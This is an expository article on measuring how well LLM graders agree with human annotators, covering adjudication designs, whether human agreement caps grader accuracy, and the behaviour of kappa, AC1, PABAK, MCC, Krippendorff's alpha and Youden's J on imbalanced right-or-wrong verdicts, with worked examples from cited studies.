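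The annotators for *VerifyBench* (2025), a set of graded answers in mathematics and three sciences, take disputed cases to a team responsible for the standards. They settle each case by discussion and add representative ones to the guidelines. Under one rule, a response is wrong if it derives the correct result but then states a different final answer. Changing the rules during labelling can make the labels inconsistent unless someone rechecks the answers labelled before each change. Rules also raise agreement even when they are questionable, because annotators who follow the same rule give the same verdict.

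### From separate verdicts to one label

The simplest design uses a single annotator. For *Physics-R1* (2026), a collection of olympiad physics problems, one person with physics training graded 100 answers. When this annotator and the LLM grader disagree, readers can't tell from the numbers which is wrong.

A second annotator can measure labeling error without correcting it. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), one person supplied all 900 labels, and a second labeled 300 of the same items only to estimate reliability. The researchers caution that this comparison doesn't show that the labels are free of error.

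The textbook-proof study also uses its second reading to correct labels. One mathematician labels 600 responses, and a second independently labels 180 of them. A third settles their disagreements and reviews responses that an annotator labeled with low confidence or couldn't judge. This improves the labels unevenly, because the second mathematician reads only 180 responses. If the first two would disagree on 10% of responses, the third sees about 18 disagreements among those 180. The second would also have disagreed with about 42 of the other 420 labels, but these go unnoticed unless the first annotator was unsure.

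Some researchers discard answers on which their annotators disagree. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* tests graders on 200 answers that had received opposite verdicts from a SymPy-based checker and OpenAI's o3 model. Two annotators judged each answer and could choose "I don't know". The researchers kept the 168 answers with matching labels, and o3 was right on 158 of them, or 94%. Its accuracy on all 200 could be anywhere from 79%, if it was wrong on every discarded answer, to 95%, if it was right on every one. The discarded answers were probably harder than the rest, so 94% is likely to be somewhat too high.

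*SCI-Verifier* (2025) gives its annotators answers on which five LLMs disagreed, and keeps only those on which all the human experts agree. The remaining answers are hard for LLMs but clear to people, so the unlabelled Gaussian formula would probably not be included. *MathDebugger* instead excludes annotators whose accuracy against the adjudicated labels is below 90%. This removes careless work, but it could also exclude a physicist who accepted Gaussian answers that the others rejected.

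### Agreement on results and on reasoning

Schmitt and colleagues measured agreement between human graders on 18 of their questions, which gave 144 pairwise comparisons. Graders rated a solution's overall progress from 0 to 3 and answered yes-or-no questions about its strengths and errors.

| What the graders judged | Same verdict |
|---|---|
| Correct end result | 93.7% |
| Understanding of the problem | 81.5% |
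| Calculation error | 70.4% |
| Mathematical insight | 68.9% |
| Incorrect logic | 66.7% |
| Overall progress, 0 to 3 | 56.2% |

The graders mostly agreed on whether the result was right but often disagreed about the reasoning. The figure for incorrect logic overstates how much they agreed, because some agreement happens by chance. If each grader reported a logical error in a random 40% of the solutions, they would agree 52% of the time. The figure for calculation errors is more surprising, since a calculation is either right or wrong. Graders may overlook a slip in a long solution, or stop checking the algebra once they find a more serious flaw.

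These percentages are approximate. The 144 comparisons come from only 18 questions, so they are not independent. The yes-or-no figures also leave out every comparison where a grader chose "Not Sure" or "N/A", which probably removes some of the hardest cases.

Agreement on reasoning can be much higher. For *PhysElite* (2026), two experts independently scored the solution process in 400 responses to olympiad physics problems, and their agreement was 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. Olympiad problems may be easier to mark because their solution methods are better established than those of research problems. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) finds that the task also matters for LLM graders.

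Human annotators can agree almost perfectly on short answers. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) needed right-or-wrong labels to test methods for detecting false statements by language models. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers. To check its grading, two annotators labelled 400 of them, half accepted by the grader and half rejected. The annotators saw the reference answers but not the grader's verdicts.

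The annotators agreed on 97.5% of the answers, a Cohen's kappa of 0.95. The grader's kappa was 0.97 with the first annotator and 0.93 with the second. On each of the two mathematics datasets, the annotators disagreed on one answer in 80, and kappa was at least 0.95 for every comparison. On HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, kappa between the annotators fell to 0.85, while the grader's kappa with the first annotator was 0.97. Chauhan and colleagues attribute the drop to ambiguous reference answers, not to the grader.

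The counts suggest another explanation. Across all five datasets, the annotators disagreed with each other on ten answers. The grader differed from the first annotator on five answers and from the second on fifteen, for a total of 20 differences. Because there are only two possible verdicts, the grader differed from exactly one annotator on each of the ten disputed answers, which accounts for ten of the differences. The other ten must come from five answers on which the grader contradicted both annotators. Those five account for all the grader's differences with the first annotator, so it sided with the first annotator on all ten disputed answers.

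If the disputed answers were just ambiguous, we would expect the grader to agree with each annotator some of the time. The second annotator may have made more mistakes, or may have followed a standard that the other two didn't share. Only a review of the ten answers could show which explanation is right. The clearest evidence against the grader is the five answers on which both annotators disagreed with it, only one of which was among the 160 mathematics answers.

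### Reconciled marks and the advantage of having helped to set them

Markers disagree much more on undergraduate proofs. Gohr, Lawn and colleagues built an AI teaching assistant at Imperial College London and tested it on 65 solutions written by experienced students, some with deliberate mistakes (*Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics*, 2026). One person marked every solution from 0 to 5, and two others split a second round of marking. The two marks matched on 21 solutions (32.3%) and were within one point of each other on 72.3%. Their correlation was 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

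An earlier study by Moore, which Gohr and colleagues cite, offers a likely reason. Four mathematics professors marked six proofs, and their marks differed more because they disagreed about how serious a mistake was than because they made errors in assessing the proofs. A marking scheme can reduce such differences, and Gohr and colleagues revised theirs several times to separate major errors from minor ones.

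One of the researchers then reviewed every disagreement and settled on a single mark, and these reconciled marks became the standard for the LLM. Gohr and colleagues don't report how often each human marker agreed with this standard, because the markers' own marks went into it. That overlap would greatly inflate the agreement. If the reviewer had chosen between the two marks by tossing a coin, each round of marking would match the reconciled marks on the 21 solutions where the two rounds already agreed and, on average, on half of the other 44. Agreement would be about 66%, double the figure between the two rounds, although a coin toss adds no information about the quality of the proofs.

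When two annotators disagree on a right-or-wrong verdict, the reviewer's decision always matches one of them. If the annotators agree on a share A of the answers, their average agreement with the adjudicated labels is therefore (1 + A)/2, regardless of how accurate the reviewer is. For example, two annotators who agree on 80% of the answers will agree with the adjudicated labels 90% of the time on average.

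A medical study, *Machine learning-enabled systematic review on coded healthcare data in heart failure research*, shows the same pattern. Kappa was 0.79 between pairs of reviewers and 0.90 between the reviewers and a third person's adjudicated labels. In each of the study's six groups, adjudication about halved the distance to perfect agreement. The formula predicts this, so the rise doesn't measure how good the adjudication was. Kappa between the computer model and the human labels also rose, from 0.78 to 0.87. This rise is more informative, because the adjudicator was not choosing between the model's verdicts and someone else's.

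### Whether human agreement is a ceiling

Researchers often treat agreement between human annotators as the highest score a grader could reach. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) estimates an upper bound for models from how well single annotators match the combined labels, but notes that a model may exceed it. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of agreement statistics, describes this limit as a long-held assumption that LLM graders now cast doubt on.

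A grader can agree with an annotator more often than two annotators agree with each other. Suppose annotators mark each answer correct or incorrect, each annotator is right on 90% of the answers, and they make their mistakes independently. Two annotators are then both right on 81% of the answers and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. A perfect grader agrees with an annotator whenever that annotator is right, which is on 90% of the answers. The majority verdict of three such annotators is right on 97.2%.

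| | Agreement with one annotator | Agreement with a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Another annotator | 82% | 88% |
| An annotator who is one of the three | – | 91% |
| A grader that is right 95% of the time | 86% | 92% |
| A perfect grader | 90% | 97% |

Even an imperfect grader can therefore exceed human–human agreement. In the first column, the limit is the annotator's accuracy, because a grader could agree with this annotator more than 90% of the time only by repeating some of the annotator's mistakes.

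Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, reach the same conclusion by simulation. Their two simulated annotators chose labels at random, with probabilities that depended on a single variable. A model trained on these labels had an average kappa of about 0.35 with the annotators, whose kappa with each other was 0.16. The model did better because it always chose the more probable label, while the annotators sometimes chose the other one. In further simulations, the annotators also used a second variable that the model couldn't see. When that variable mattered enough, the model agreed with the annotators less than they agreed with each other. A grader that compares two formulas without the problem statement similarly lacks information that human annotators can use.

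Human–human agreement does limit how accurate the annotators can be. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) derive a bound in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*. The simplest case is two equally accurate annotators. If each is right with probability p, and one being right doesn't make the other less likely to be right, both are right at least p² of the time. Since they agree whenever both are right, p can't exceed the square root of their agreement. Agreement of 82% caps their accuracy at about 90.6%, close to the 90% assumed above. For the graders in *IMProofBench*, 66.7% agreement on incorrect logic would cap accuracy at about 82%.

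They also show when a model's agreement with a consensus label is a lower bound on its accuracy. For right-or-wrong verdicts, the model has to be right more often than wrong on the answers that the consensus gets wrong. When this condition holds, a model whose agreement with the consensus exceeds the cap on the annotators' accuracy is more accurate than the average annotator, provided the sample is large enough.

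The condition fails when the grader and the annotators make the same mistake, for example by following an incorrect reference answer. The Gaussian response raises a more basic problem, because it has no true verdict unless a rule specifies which convention counts. Without that rule, a grader can agree with one of the two physicists but can't be more accurate than either.

Published studies often compare a grader's agreement with the human consensus to the agreement between pairs of annotators, which favors the grader. For *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), three annotators rated conversations between students and LLM mathematics tutors. Pairs of annotators had an average kappa of 0.51 to 0.55, while the LLM graders reached 0.74 to 0.91 against the annotators' consensus. *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026) reports a similar gap in ratings of scientific figures and warns against interpreting the gap as superhuman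 performance.

*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) reports agreement on 168 images scored by four annotators and an LLM grader. Kappa averaged 0.53 between pairs of annotators. The grader's kappa was 0.73 against the majority label and 0.53 to 0.58 against individual annotators, so it agreed with individual annotators about as well as they agreed with each other.

The same adjustment weakens a result on scientific formulas. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts and an LLM grader judged whether laws proposed by models were valid. The grader's kappa against the experts' combined label was 0.82, and kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.82 to 0.91. The researchers conclude that the grader is comparable to a human expert. But the combined label should be easier to match than a single expert's, and the grader's kappa still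 only equaled the lowest kappa between two experts.

A fairer test holds out one annotator at a time and compares both that person and the LLM with the remaining annotators. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) uses a test like this for GPT-4o's marks on students' written answers to a science task. The researchers let GPT-4o mark the full set only after it met the study's standard of being no worse than the human annotators.

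Even a fair comparison between a grader and human labels has little value when the humans barely agree with each other. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), an astronomy pilot study, reported a kappa of only 0.17 between two human readers. Every LLM agreed with the expert reader slightly better than this, but 0.17 is a very low standard to beat. The two strongest LLMs had a kappa of 0.60 with each other, so a study that compared only LLMs would have made the labels look far more reliable than they were. The researchers plan to use fewer categories, define them by conditions that a reader can check, and measure human–human agreement again before testing another grader.

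## Agreement statistics for right-or-wrong verdicts

Because observed agreement can be high even if a grader never detects an error, statisticians have devised coefficients that subtract the agreement expected by chance. Cohen's kappa is the best known, and many of the figures in the previous section are kappas. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 medical studies that used LLM graders, lists kappa among the commonly reported measures, along with simple agreement and correlation. The coefficients estimate chance agreement differently, so when nearly all the answers in a sample are right, the same verdicts can produce a kappa of 0.47 and a value of 0.94 on another coefficient, AC1.

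### Formulas for two raters

Let the letters a to d stand for the four counts in the two-by-two table.

| | Human label: right | Human label: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader accepts** | a | b |
| **Grader rejects** | c | d |

The total is n = a + b + c + d, and observed agreement is p = (a + d)/n. The grader accepts a share g = (a + b)/n of the answers, and the annotator accepts a share h = (a + c)/n, which is also the prevalence. The average of g and h is m. Most of the coefficients then have the form

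coefficient = (p − e)/(1 − e)

where e is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is the agreement the raters achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have achieved. The coefficient is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 when agreement is no better than expected, and negative when it is worse.

| Coefficient | Expected agreement e | Assumption about chance |
|---|---|---|
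| Cohen's kappa | gh + (1 − g)(1 − h) | Each rater guesses on every answer, at that rater's own acceptance rate |
| Scott's pi | m² + (1 − m)² | Both raters guess on every answer, at the same acceptance rate |
| PABAK | 1/2 | Both raters toss a fair coin on every answer |
| Gwet's AC1 | 2m(1 − m) | Raters toss a fair coin, but only on some answers |

The invented sample of 100 answers in the first section had counts of 57, 4, 3 and 36, so p = 0.93, g = 0.61 and h = 0.60. Two raters who guessed at rates g and h would both accept 36.6% of the answers and both reject 15.6%, which makes e = 0.522. Kappa is therefore (0.93 − 0.522)/(1 − 0.522), or 0.85. The choice of coefficient hardly matters when right and wrong answers are both common, as they are here. Pi is also 0.85, PABAK is 0.86 and AC1 is 0.87.

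Unlike kappa, pi assumes that the two raters' acceptance rates, g and h, are equal, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* explains. Its expected agreement is larger than kappa's by (g − h)²/2, so pi is never higher than kappa. The gap grows when one rater is much more lenient than the other.

Prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) equals 2p − 1 when there are two categories, where p is the observed agreement. It only rescales p, so it adds no information. For example, agreement of 95% always gives a PABAK of 0.90.

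Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, bases AC1 on the assumption that raters agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing, and that they guess on an unknown share of the answers. He sets the probability of agreement at 1/2 when a guess occurs. He estimates how often guessing occurs by 4m(1 − m), which is 1 when half of the verdicts are acceptances and approaches 0 when nearly all are. The product, 2m(1 − m), is AC1's estimate of chance agreement. AC1 therefore treats a very high acceptance rate as evidence that the raters are not guessing. Its chance term and Scott's, m² + (1 − m)², add up to 1.

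The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of verdicts when acceptance is coded as 1 and rejection as 0:

MCC = (ad − bc)/√((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) has no separate term for chance agreement, but like kappa it is zero when the grader's verdicts are statistically unrelated to the labels. MCC and kappa are equal when both raters accept the same number of answers, and otherwise kappa is closer to zero. MCC is undefined if either rater gives every answer the same verdict. *Seeing Clearly without Training* (2026), a study of errors by models that interpret satellite images, reports observed agreement, kappa and MCC.

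### Several annotators and missing labels

Fleiss's kappa extends Scott's pi to any fixed number of annotators. For each answer, it takes the share of annotator pairs that agree. If r annotators mark an answer and s of them accept it, that share is

(s(s − 1) + (r − s)(r − s − 1))/(r(r − 1))

When three annotators split two to one, only one of the three pairs agrees, so the answer contributes 1/3. Suppose three annotators mark 100 answers. They all accept 80, all reject 14, and accept the remaining six by two votes to one. Average agreement is (94 + 6/3)/100, or 0.96. Of the 300 verdicts, 252 are acceptances, so m = 0.84 and expected agreement is 0.84² + 0.16², or 0.73. Fleiss's kappa is then 0.85.

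This formula requires the same number of verdicts on every answer. Krippendorff's alpha doesn't, so it suits studies in which some labels are missing. It compares disagreements instead of agreements:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement/expected disagreement

Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, computed over answers with at least two verdicts. Suppose these answers have N verdicts in total, N₊ acceptances and N₋ rejections. Expected disagreement is the probability that two verdicts drawn from the whole pool differ, 2N₊N₋/(N(N − 1)). Observed disagreement is the sum of 2s(k − s)/(k − 1) over the answers, divided by N, where k is the number of verdicts on an answer and s is the number of acceptances. With two raters and no missing labels, alpha exceeds Scott's pi by only (1 − pi)/(2n), where n is the number of answers.

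An answer with only one verdict does not count toward alpha. In the textbook-proof study described earlier, a second mathematician labelled only 180 of 600 responses, so alpha would measure agreement on those 180. AC1 also works with several raters and, according to *Similarity corpus on microbial transcriptional regulation*, can handle missing data.

These coefficients are usually close when no labels are missing. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025), three annotators marked 1,994 answers to factual questions as 0, 0.5 or 1. Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, both counting near misses as partial agreement, were 0.79, and Cohen's kappa averaged 0.80 across pairs of annotators.

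An LLM grader should not be pooled with the human annotators in a single agreement coefficient. With three annotators and one grader, three of the six pairs are human–human, so good agreement among the annotators can hide a poor grader. Cohen's kappa between the grader and each annotator, or between the grader and the adjudicated label, avoids this problem.

### Two samples with 95% agreement

The coefficients give different values when one verdict is much more common than the other. For example, suppose a grader makes five false acceptances and five false rejections in each of two samples of 200 answers. Half the answers are right in the first sample, and 95% are right in the second.

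| | Balanced sample | Mostly right sample |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 95 | 185 |
| False acceptances | 5 | 5 |
| False rejections | 5 | 5 |
| Both reject | 95 | 5 |
| **Observed agreement** | 95% | 95% |
| **Prevalence** | 50% | 95% |
| **Sensitivity** | 95% | 97% |
| **Specificity** | 95% | 50% |
| **Cohen's kappa** | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| **Scott's pi** | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| **MCC** | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| **PABAK** | 0.90 | 0.90 |
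| **AC1** | 0.90 | 0.94 |

In the balanced sample, the grader and the annotator each accept half of the answers, so expected agreement is 0.50 under every formula. Chance-corrected agreement is therefore (0.95 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.90.

In the mostly right sample, the grader and the annotator each accept 95% of the answers. Two raters accepting answers at random at that rate would agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%. The grader and the annotator agree on 95%, which is 4.5 percentage points above chance out of a possible 9.5, so kappa is 0.045/0.095, or 0.47. For AC1, chance agreement is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5%, so AC1 is (0.95 − 0.095)/0.905, or 0.94.

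The mostly right sample contains ten wrong answers, and the grader accepted five of them, the number expected from coin tosses. Yet observed agreement and PABAK are the same for both samples, and AC1 is higher for the mostly right one.

### Why most answers in a sample are now right

Strong models now answer most questions correctly on many benchmarks, including collections of competition problems such as MATH, which were very hard for models in 2021. If a model solves 95% of the problems, a random sample of 200 responses will include only about ten wrong ones, so the grader's verdict on each wrong response shifts the measured specificity by about ten percentage points.

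On a benchmark where most models do poorly, the imbalance is reversed: right answers are scarce, so the sample measures sensitivity poorly. Kappa does not distinguish between the two situations, because swapping "right" and "wrong" leaves it unchanged.

In a hybrid grader, prevalence also depends on the stage. The earlier estimate from Huang and colleagues' data puts the prevalence of correct responses at about 17% for an LLM that sees only the Hugging Face checker's rejections, even if most of the graded model's responses are right.

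### The dispute over the kappa paradox

Feinstein and Cicchetti described two paradoxes of kappa in 1990. Kappa can be low when observed agreement is high, and, for the same observed agreement, it can be higher when two raters accept answers at different rates. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) gives examples of both. In two of its tables, the raters agree on 60% of cases. Kappa is 0.13 when one rater says yes to 60% of cases and the other to 70%. It is 0.26 when the rates are 60% and 30%, even though these two raters differ much more in leniency.

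Byrt, Bishop and Carlin, who proposed PABAK in 1993, measured the two effects with a prevalence index, PI = (a − d)/n, and a bias index, BI = (b − c)/n. Substituting these into the definition of kappa gives

kappa = (PABAK − PI² + BI²)/(1 − PI² + BI²)

Kappa falls when one verdict is much more common than the other, which PI measures, and rises when the raters differ in leniency, which BI measures. In the mostly right sample, PI is 0.9 and BI is 0, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.81)/(1 − 0.81), or 0.47. Byrt and colleagues advised researchers to report both indices with kappa. Shankar and Bangdiwala note that researchers often don't report several indices together.

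Critics of kappa object to its model of chance. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* points out that two raters may put most cases in one category because they correctly recognize that most belong there. Kappa makes no allowance for this expertise. A physicist may accept 95% of a strong model's answers after checking each one, but the formula for expected agreement treats every verdict as a guess with a 95% chance of acceptance.

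Gwet supports this objection with a simulation in which 95% of the cases are positive. Each simulated rater guesses by tossing a fair coin on a small share of cases and classifies the rest correctly. Gwet compares each coefficient with a "true" value, calculated from how often the raters guess. When both raters guessed on 5% of cases, kappa was on average 32% to 39% too low, depending on the sample size, while AC1 was within 1% of the true value.

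But these simulated raters are equally accurate on positive and negative cases. A rater who guesses 5% of the time classifies 97.5% of each correctly. The simulation therefore includes no rater like the grader in the mostly right sample, which accepts 97% of right answers and half of the wrong ones. It shows that AC1 works well for raters who make few mistakes of either kind, but not that AC1 would reveal that a grader misses errors.

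Defenders of kappa can point to the first section's grader, which accepts every answer. On the mostly right sample, its kappa would be 0, but its PABAK would be 0.90 and its AC1 0.95, slightly higher than the AC1 of the grader that caught half of the wrong answers. The B-statistic, which Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend as an alternative, would also be 0.95.

Gwet's example against kappa and pi illustrates the same problem. Two raters classify 125 people and agree on 94.4% of them, yet pi is −0.03. Gwet finds this counterintuitive because the raters seem highly reliable. Suppose instead that rater A is an LLM grader and rater B is the human annotator, who labels 120 answers right and five wrong. The grader accepts all five wrong answers and rejects two right ones. AC1 is 0.94, but every rejection is a mistake and specificity is zero.

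Much of the dispute is about how raters guess. Gwet assumes that unsure raters choose either verdict with equal probability. An LLM that can't follow the algebra may instead lean towards accepting, especially under lenient instructions like those in the SageMath study. Two graders that each accepted 95% of answers at random would agree on 90.5% of them, with a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.90.

A low kappa does not prove that a grader detects errors badly. Even if a grader's sensitivity and specificity both stay at 95%, its kappa changes with the share of right answers in the sample.

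| Prevalence | Kappa | AC1 | Share of rejections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 95% |
| 80% | 0.85 | 0.92 | 83% |
| 95% | 0.63 | 0.94 | 50% |
| 99% | 0.26 | 0.95 | 16% |

The grader's error rates are the same in every row, but kappa falls from 0.90 to 0.26. The last column shows why. At 99% prevalence, there are so many right answers that rejecting 5% of them produces far more false rejections than there are wrong answers to catch. The lower kappa is useful to someone using the grader to find a model's mistakes, but misleading to someone comparing kappas from two benchmarks to decide which grader is better. At 95% prevalence this grader has a kappa of 0.63, so prevalence alone accounts for more than half of the drop from 0.90 to 0.47 in the earlier example. The change in error rates accounts for the rest.

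Recent papers disagree about whether to use kappa when verdicts are imbalanced. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its validation sets are deliberately skewed, and reports observed agreement, PABAK and AC1 instead. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) uses AC1 as its main measure because kappa fell towards zero in its most imbalanced groups of search results. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) uses kappa, which it describes as robust to imbalance, because it expects an excess of negative verdicts. The choice of coefficient also determines whether the reported agreement reveals poor detection of the rare verdict.

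Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, reject both kinds of coefficient for choosing an LLM grader. They argue that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the correct labels are known, and recommend a statistic that doesn't depend on prevalence, Youden's J:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, equals (J + 1)/2, so it contains the same information as J. In the mostly right sample, J is 0.47 and balanced accuracy is 0.74. If the grader's error rates are the same for two models, the measured difference between their benchmark scores is J times the true difference. At this J, a true gap of ten percentage points would be measured as 4.7 points.

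One of their examples compares two graders that look for rule violations in 1,000 responses, of which 83 contain one. Judge A finds 76% of the violations and clears 85% of the acceptable responses. Judge B finds 57% and clears 92%. Observed agreement is higher for B (90% against 85%), but J is higher for A (0.61 against 0.49). Kappa, calculated from their counts, is also higher for B (0.42 against 0.38). On this sample, A's extra false alarms outnumber the extra violations it finds, and each false alarm is a disagreement in the kappa calculation.

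Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three graders. Choosing by balanced accuracy found the grader that ranked models best in 75.2% of cases, compared with 67.5% for observed agreement. The simulation drew the graders' error rates at random between 0 and 1, so many of the graders were much worse than those anyone would consider for a benchmark. It also didn't test kappa or AC1.

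J assumes the human label is correct, which is doubtful for some formulas, such as an unlabelled Gaussian answer. It is also independent of prevalence only if wrong answers are equally easy to detect in every sample. A strong model's errors may be subtler than a weak model's, in which case the grader's specificity, and therefore J, would fall as the graded models improve.

### A kappa of 0.067 with 92.6% agreement

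In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied how LLM agents reason in eight scientific domains. A language model labelled the steps in each agent's work, for example as a hypothesis or a test, and drew links between them. To check these annotations, three experts reviewed a sample of 25 records. Pairs of experts agreed on 92.6% of the annotations, but their kappa was 0.067. The researchers say kappa was low because the large majority of annotations were correct. They consider prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), which was 0.853, more informative, and conclude that disagreements were rare.

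The published percentages and kappas are detailed enough to work out how many annotations each expert called wrong.

| Experts | Annotations both reviewed | Called wrong by each | Called wrong by both | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 975 | 95 and 5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1 and 3 | 759 | 69 and 17 | 11 | 1.9 |
| 2 and 3 | 758 | 3 and 17 | 0 | 0.1 |

Expert 1 found 95 mistakes and expert 2 found five, with none in common. They agreed only on annotations that both approved, so their high agreement is not evidence that they would recognize the same mistake. A kappa near zero describes this accurately. However, expert 2 reported too few mistakes for the data to show whether the two would agree on clear errors.

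Expert 1 reported 11 of the 17 mistakes that expert 3 found, nearly six times as many as chance would produce. Their kappas were 0.20 for the labels and 0.23 for the links. The published 0.067 is the average of these two values and four slightly negative ones, so readers can't tell from it that only this pair agreed about errors more than chance would predict. This is even harder to see from PABAK, which is highest (0.976) for the labels that experts 2 and 3 reviewed, where they reported no mistakes in common.

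Neither expert's verdict is the truth here, so sensitivity and specificity don't apply. For such cases, Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed a separate agreement figure for each verdict. Positive agreement is 2a/(2a + b + c), and negative agreement is 2d/(2d + b + c). For the links, negative agreement was 0 between experts 1 and 2 and 0.28 between experts 1 and 3. These figures show where the experts disagree more clearly than any of the single coefficients.

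The study also reports 95.7% agreement between the experts and the language model and notes that this exceeds the human–human figure. But it counted an expert's approval of the model's annotation as agreement, so reviewers who approved everything would have raised the figure to 100%.

### Verbal labels for kappa

Papers often translate kappa into words with a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977.

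| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0.00 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1.00 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions of their kappa scale were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes, though they also recommended the scale as a useful guide. Its labels are much too generous for checking formulas, because benchmarks often rank models that differ by only two or three percentage points. In a balanced sample where the grader and the annotator accept equal numbers of answers, kappa equals 2p − 1, where p is the proportion of answers on which they agree. The grader therefore disagrees with the annotator on 9.5% of answers at a kappa of 0.81, which the scale labels "almost perfect", and on 15% at 0.70, which it labels "substantial".

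The label also changes with the sample. The grader with 95% sensitivity and specificity is "almost perfect" at 50% prevalence, "substantial" at 95% and "fair" at 99%. An overall kappa can also hide large differences between tasks. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* reports overall kappas of 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56 for three LLM graders and calls them "substantial" or "moderate", but agreement on individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. Similarly, a grader of formulas could agree closely with humans on polynomials and poorly on answers with units.

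The scale makes small differences near a boundary look more important than they are. Han and colleagues applied it to 54 LLM graders, and the best had kappas slightly above or below 0.80. The average kappa between humans in their study, 0.801, falls in the gap between "substantial" and "almost perfect" as the scale is usually written.

The scale is even less suitable for other coefficients. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that AC1 values can't be compared with kappas and shouldn't be given the scale's labels. The grader that accepts everything has an AC1 of 0.95, which the scale would label "almost perfect".

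### The minimum report

A validation study of an LLM grader should report at least the following, shown here for the mostly right sample.

| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Full table | 185 accepted by both, 5 false acceptances, 5 false rejections, 5 rejected by both |
| Sensitivity | 97% (95% interval: 94% to 99%) |
| Specificity | 50% (95% interval: 24% to 76%) |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.47 |
| Prevalence | 95% |

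Readers can use the four counts to calculate every two-rater coefficient above, including any that the researchers left out, and to see whether the grader is too lenient or too strict. The study should separately count answers on which the grader gave no verdict.

Sensitivity and specificity measure separately the two kinds of grading error that observed agreement combines: rejecting correct answers and accepting incorrect ones. Their confidence intervals, covered in a later section, show how precisely each rate is estimated. Here sensitivity is estimated from 190 correct answers and specificity from only ten incorrect ones. The data are consistent with the grader catching anywhere from a quarter to three quarters of incorrect answers, so no coefficient calculated from this sample can establish how well it detects them.

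A chance-corrected coefficient gives a single figure to compare with human–human agreement on the same answers, but *Statistical Methods For Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment* (2002) cautions that such coefficients provide only a broad picture. Kappa is a reasonable default because it is widely used and is zero for a grader that accepts everything. Researchers should choose the coefficient before they see the results, since different coefficients can give 0.47 and 0.94 for the same table. If some answers lack labels or there are several annotators, Krippendorff's alpha can summarize agreement among the humans.

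Interpreting kappa requires knowing the prevalence, which may differ between the validation sample and the benchmark. For example, the high kappas that Chauhan and colleagues report apply to a sample split equally between accepted and rejected answers. A grader with the same sensitivity and specificity would have a lower kappa on a random sample of a strong model's responses. A study that balances its sample should therefore report the prevalence in the sample and an estimate of the prevalence in the full set of responses.

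## Agreement statistics for partial credit

Suppose a response to the capacitor problem correctly derives 4πε·ab/(b − a) for a full sphere, then adds two full spheres instead of two halves. Its final formula is wrong, but most examiners would give it some marks. When marks run from 0 to 5 or 0 to 10, a grader can be nearly right, which the two-by-two table can't show. The statistics have to measure separately how far the grader's marks are from the human marks, in which direction, and whether better solutions get higher marks, because a grader can do well on one of these and badly on another.

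### Three graders with the same average error

Suppose an examiner marks five solutions out of 10, and three graders mark the same five.

| | Marks | Mean absolute error | Mean signed error | Pearson | Spearman | Quadratic weighted kappa | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Harsh grader | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 2 | −2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
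| Compressed grader | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 2 | +2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Erratic grader | 4, 2, 9, 5, 10 | 2 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

Let hᵢ be the examiner's mark for solution i, gᵢ the grader's mark, and n the number of solutions. The first two statistics are

mean absolute error = Σ|gᵢ − hᵢ|/n

mean signed error = Σ(gᵢ − hᵢ)/n

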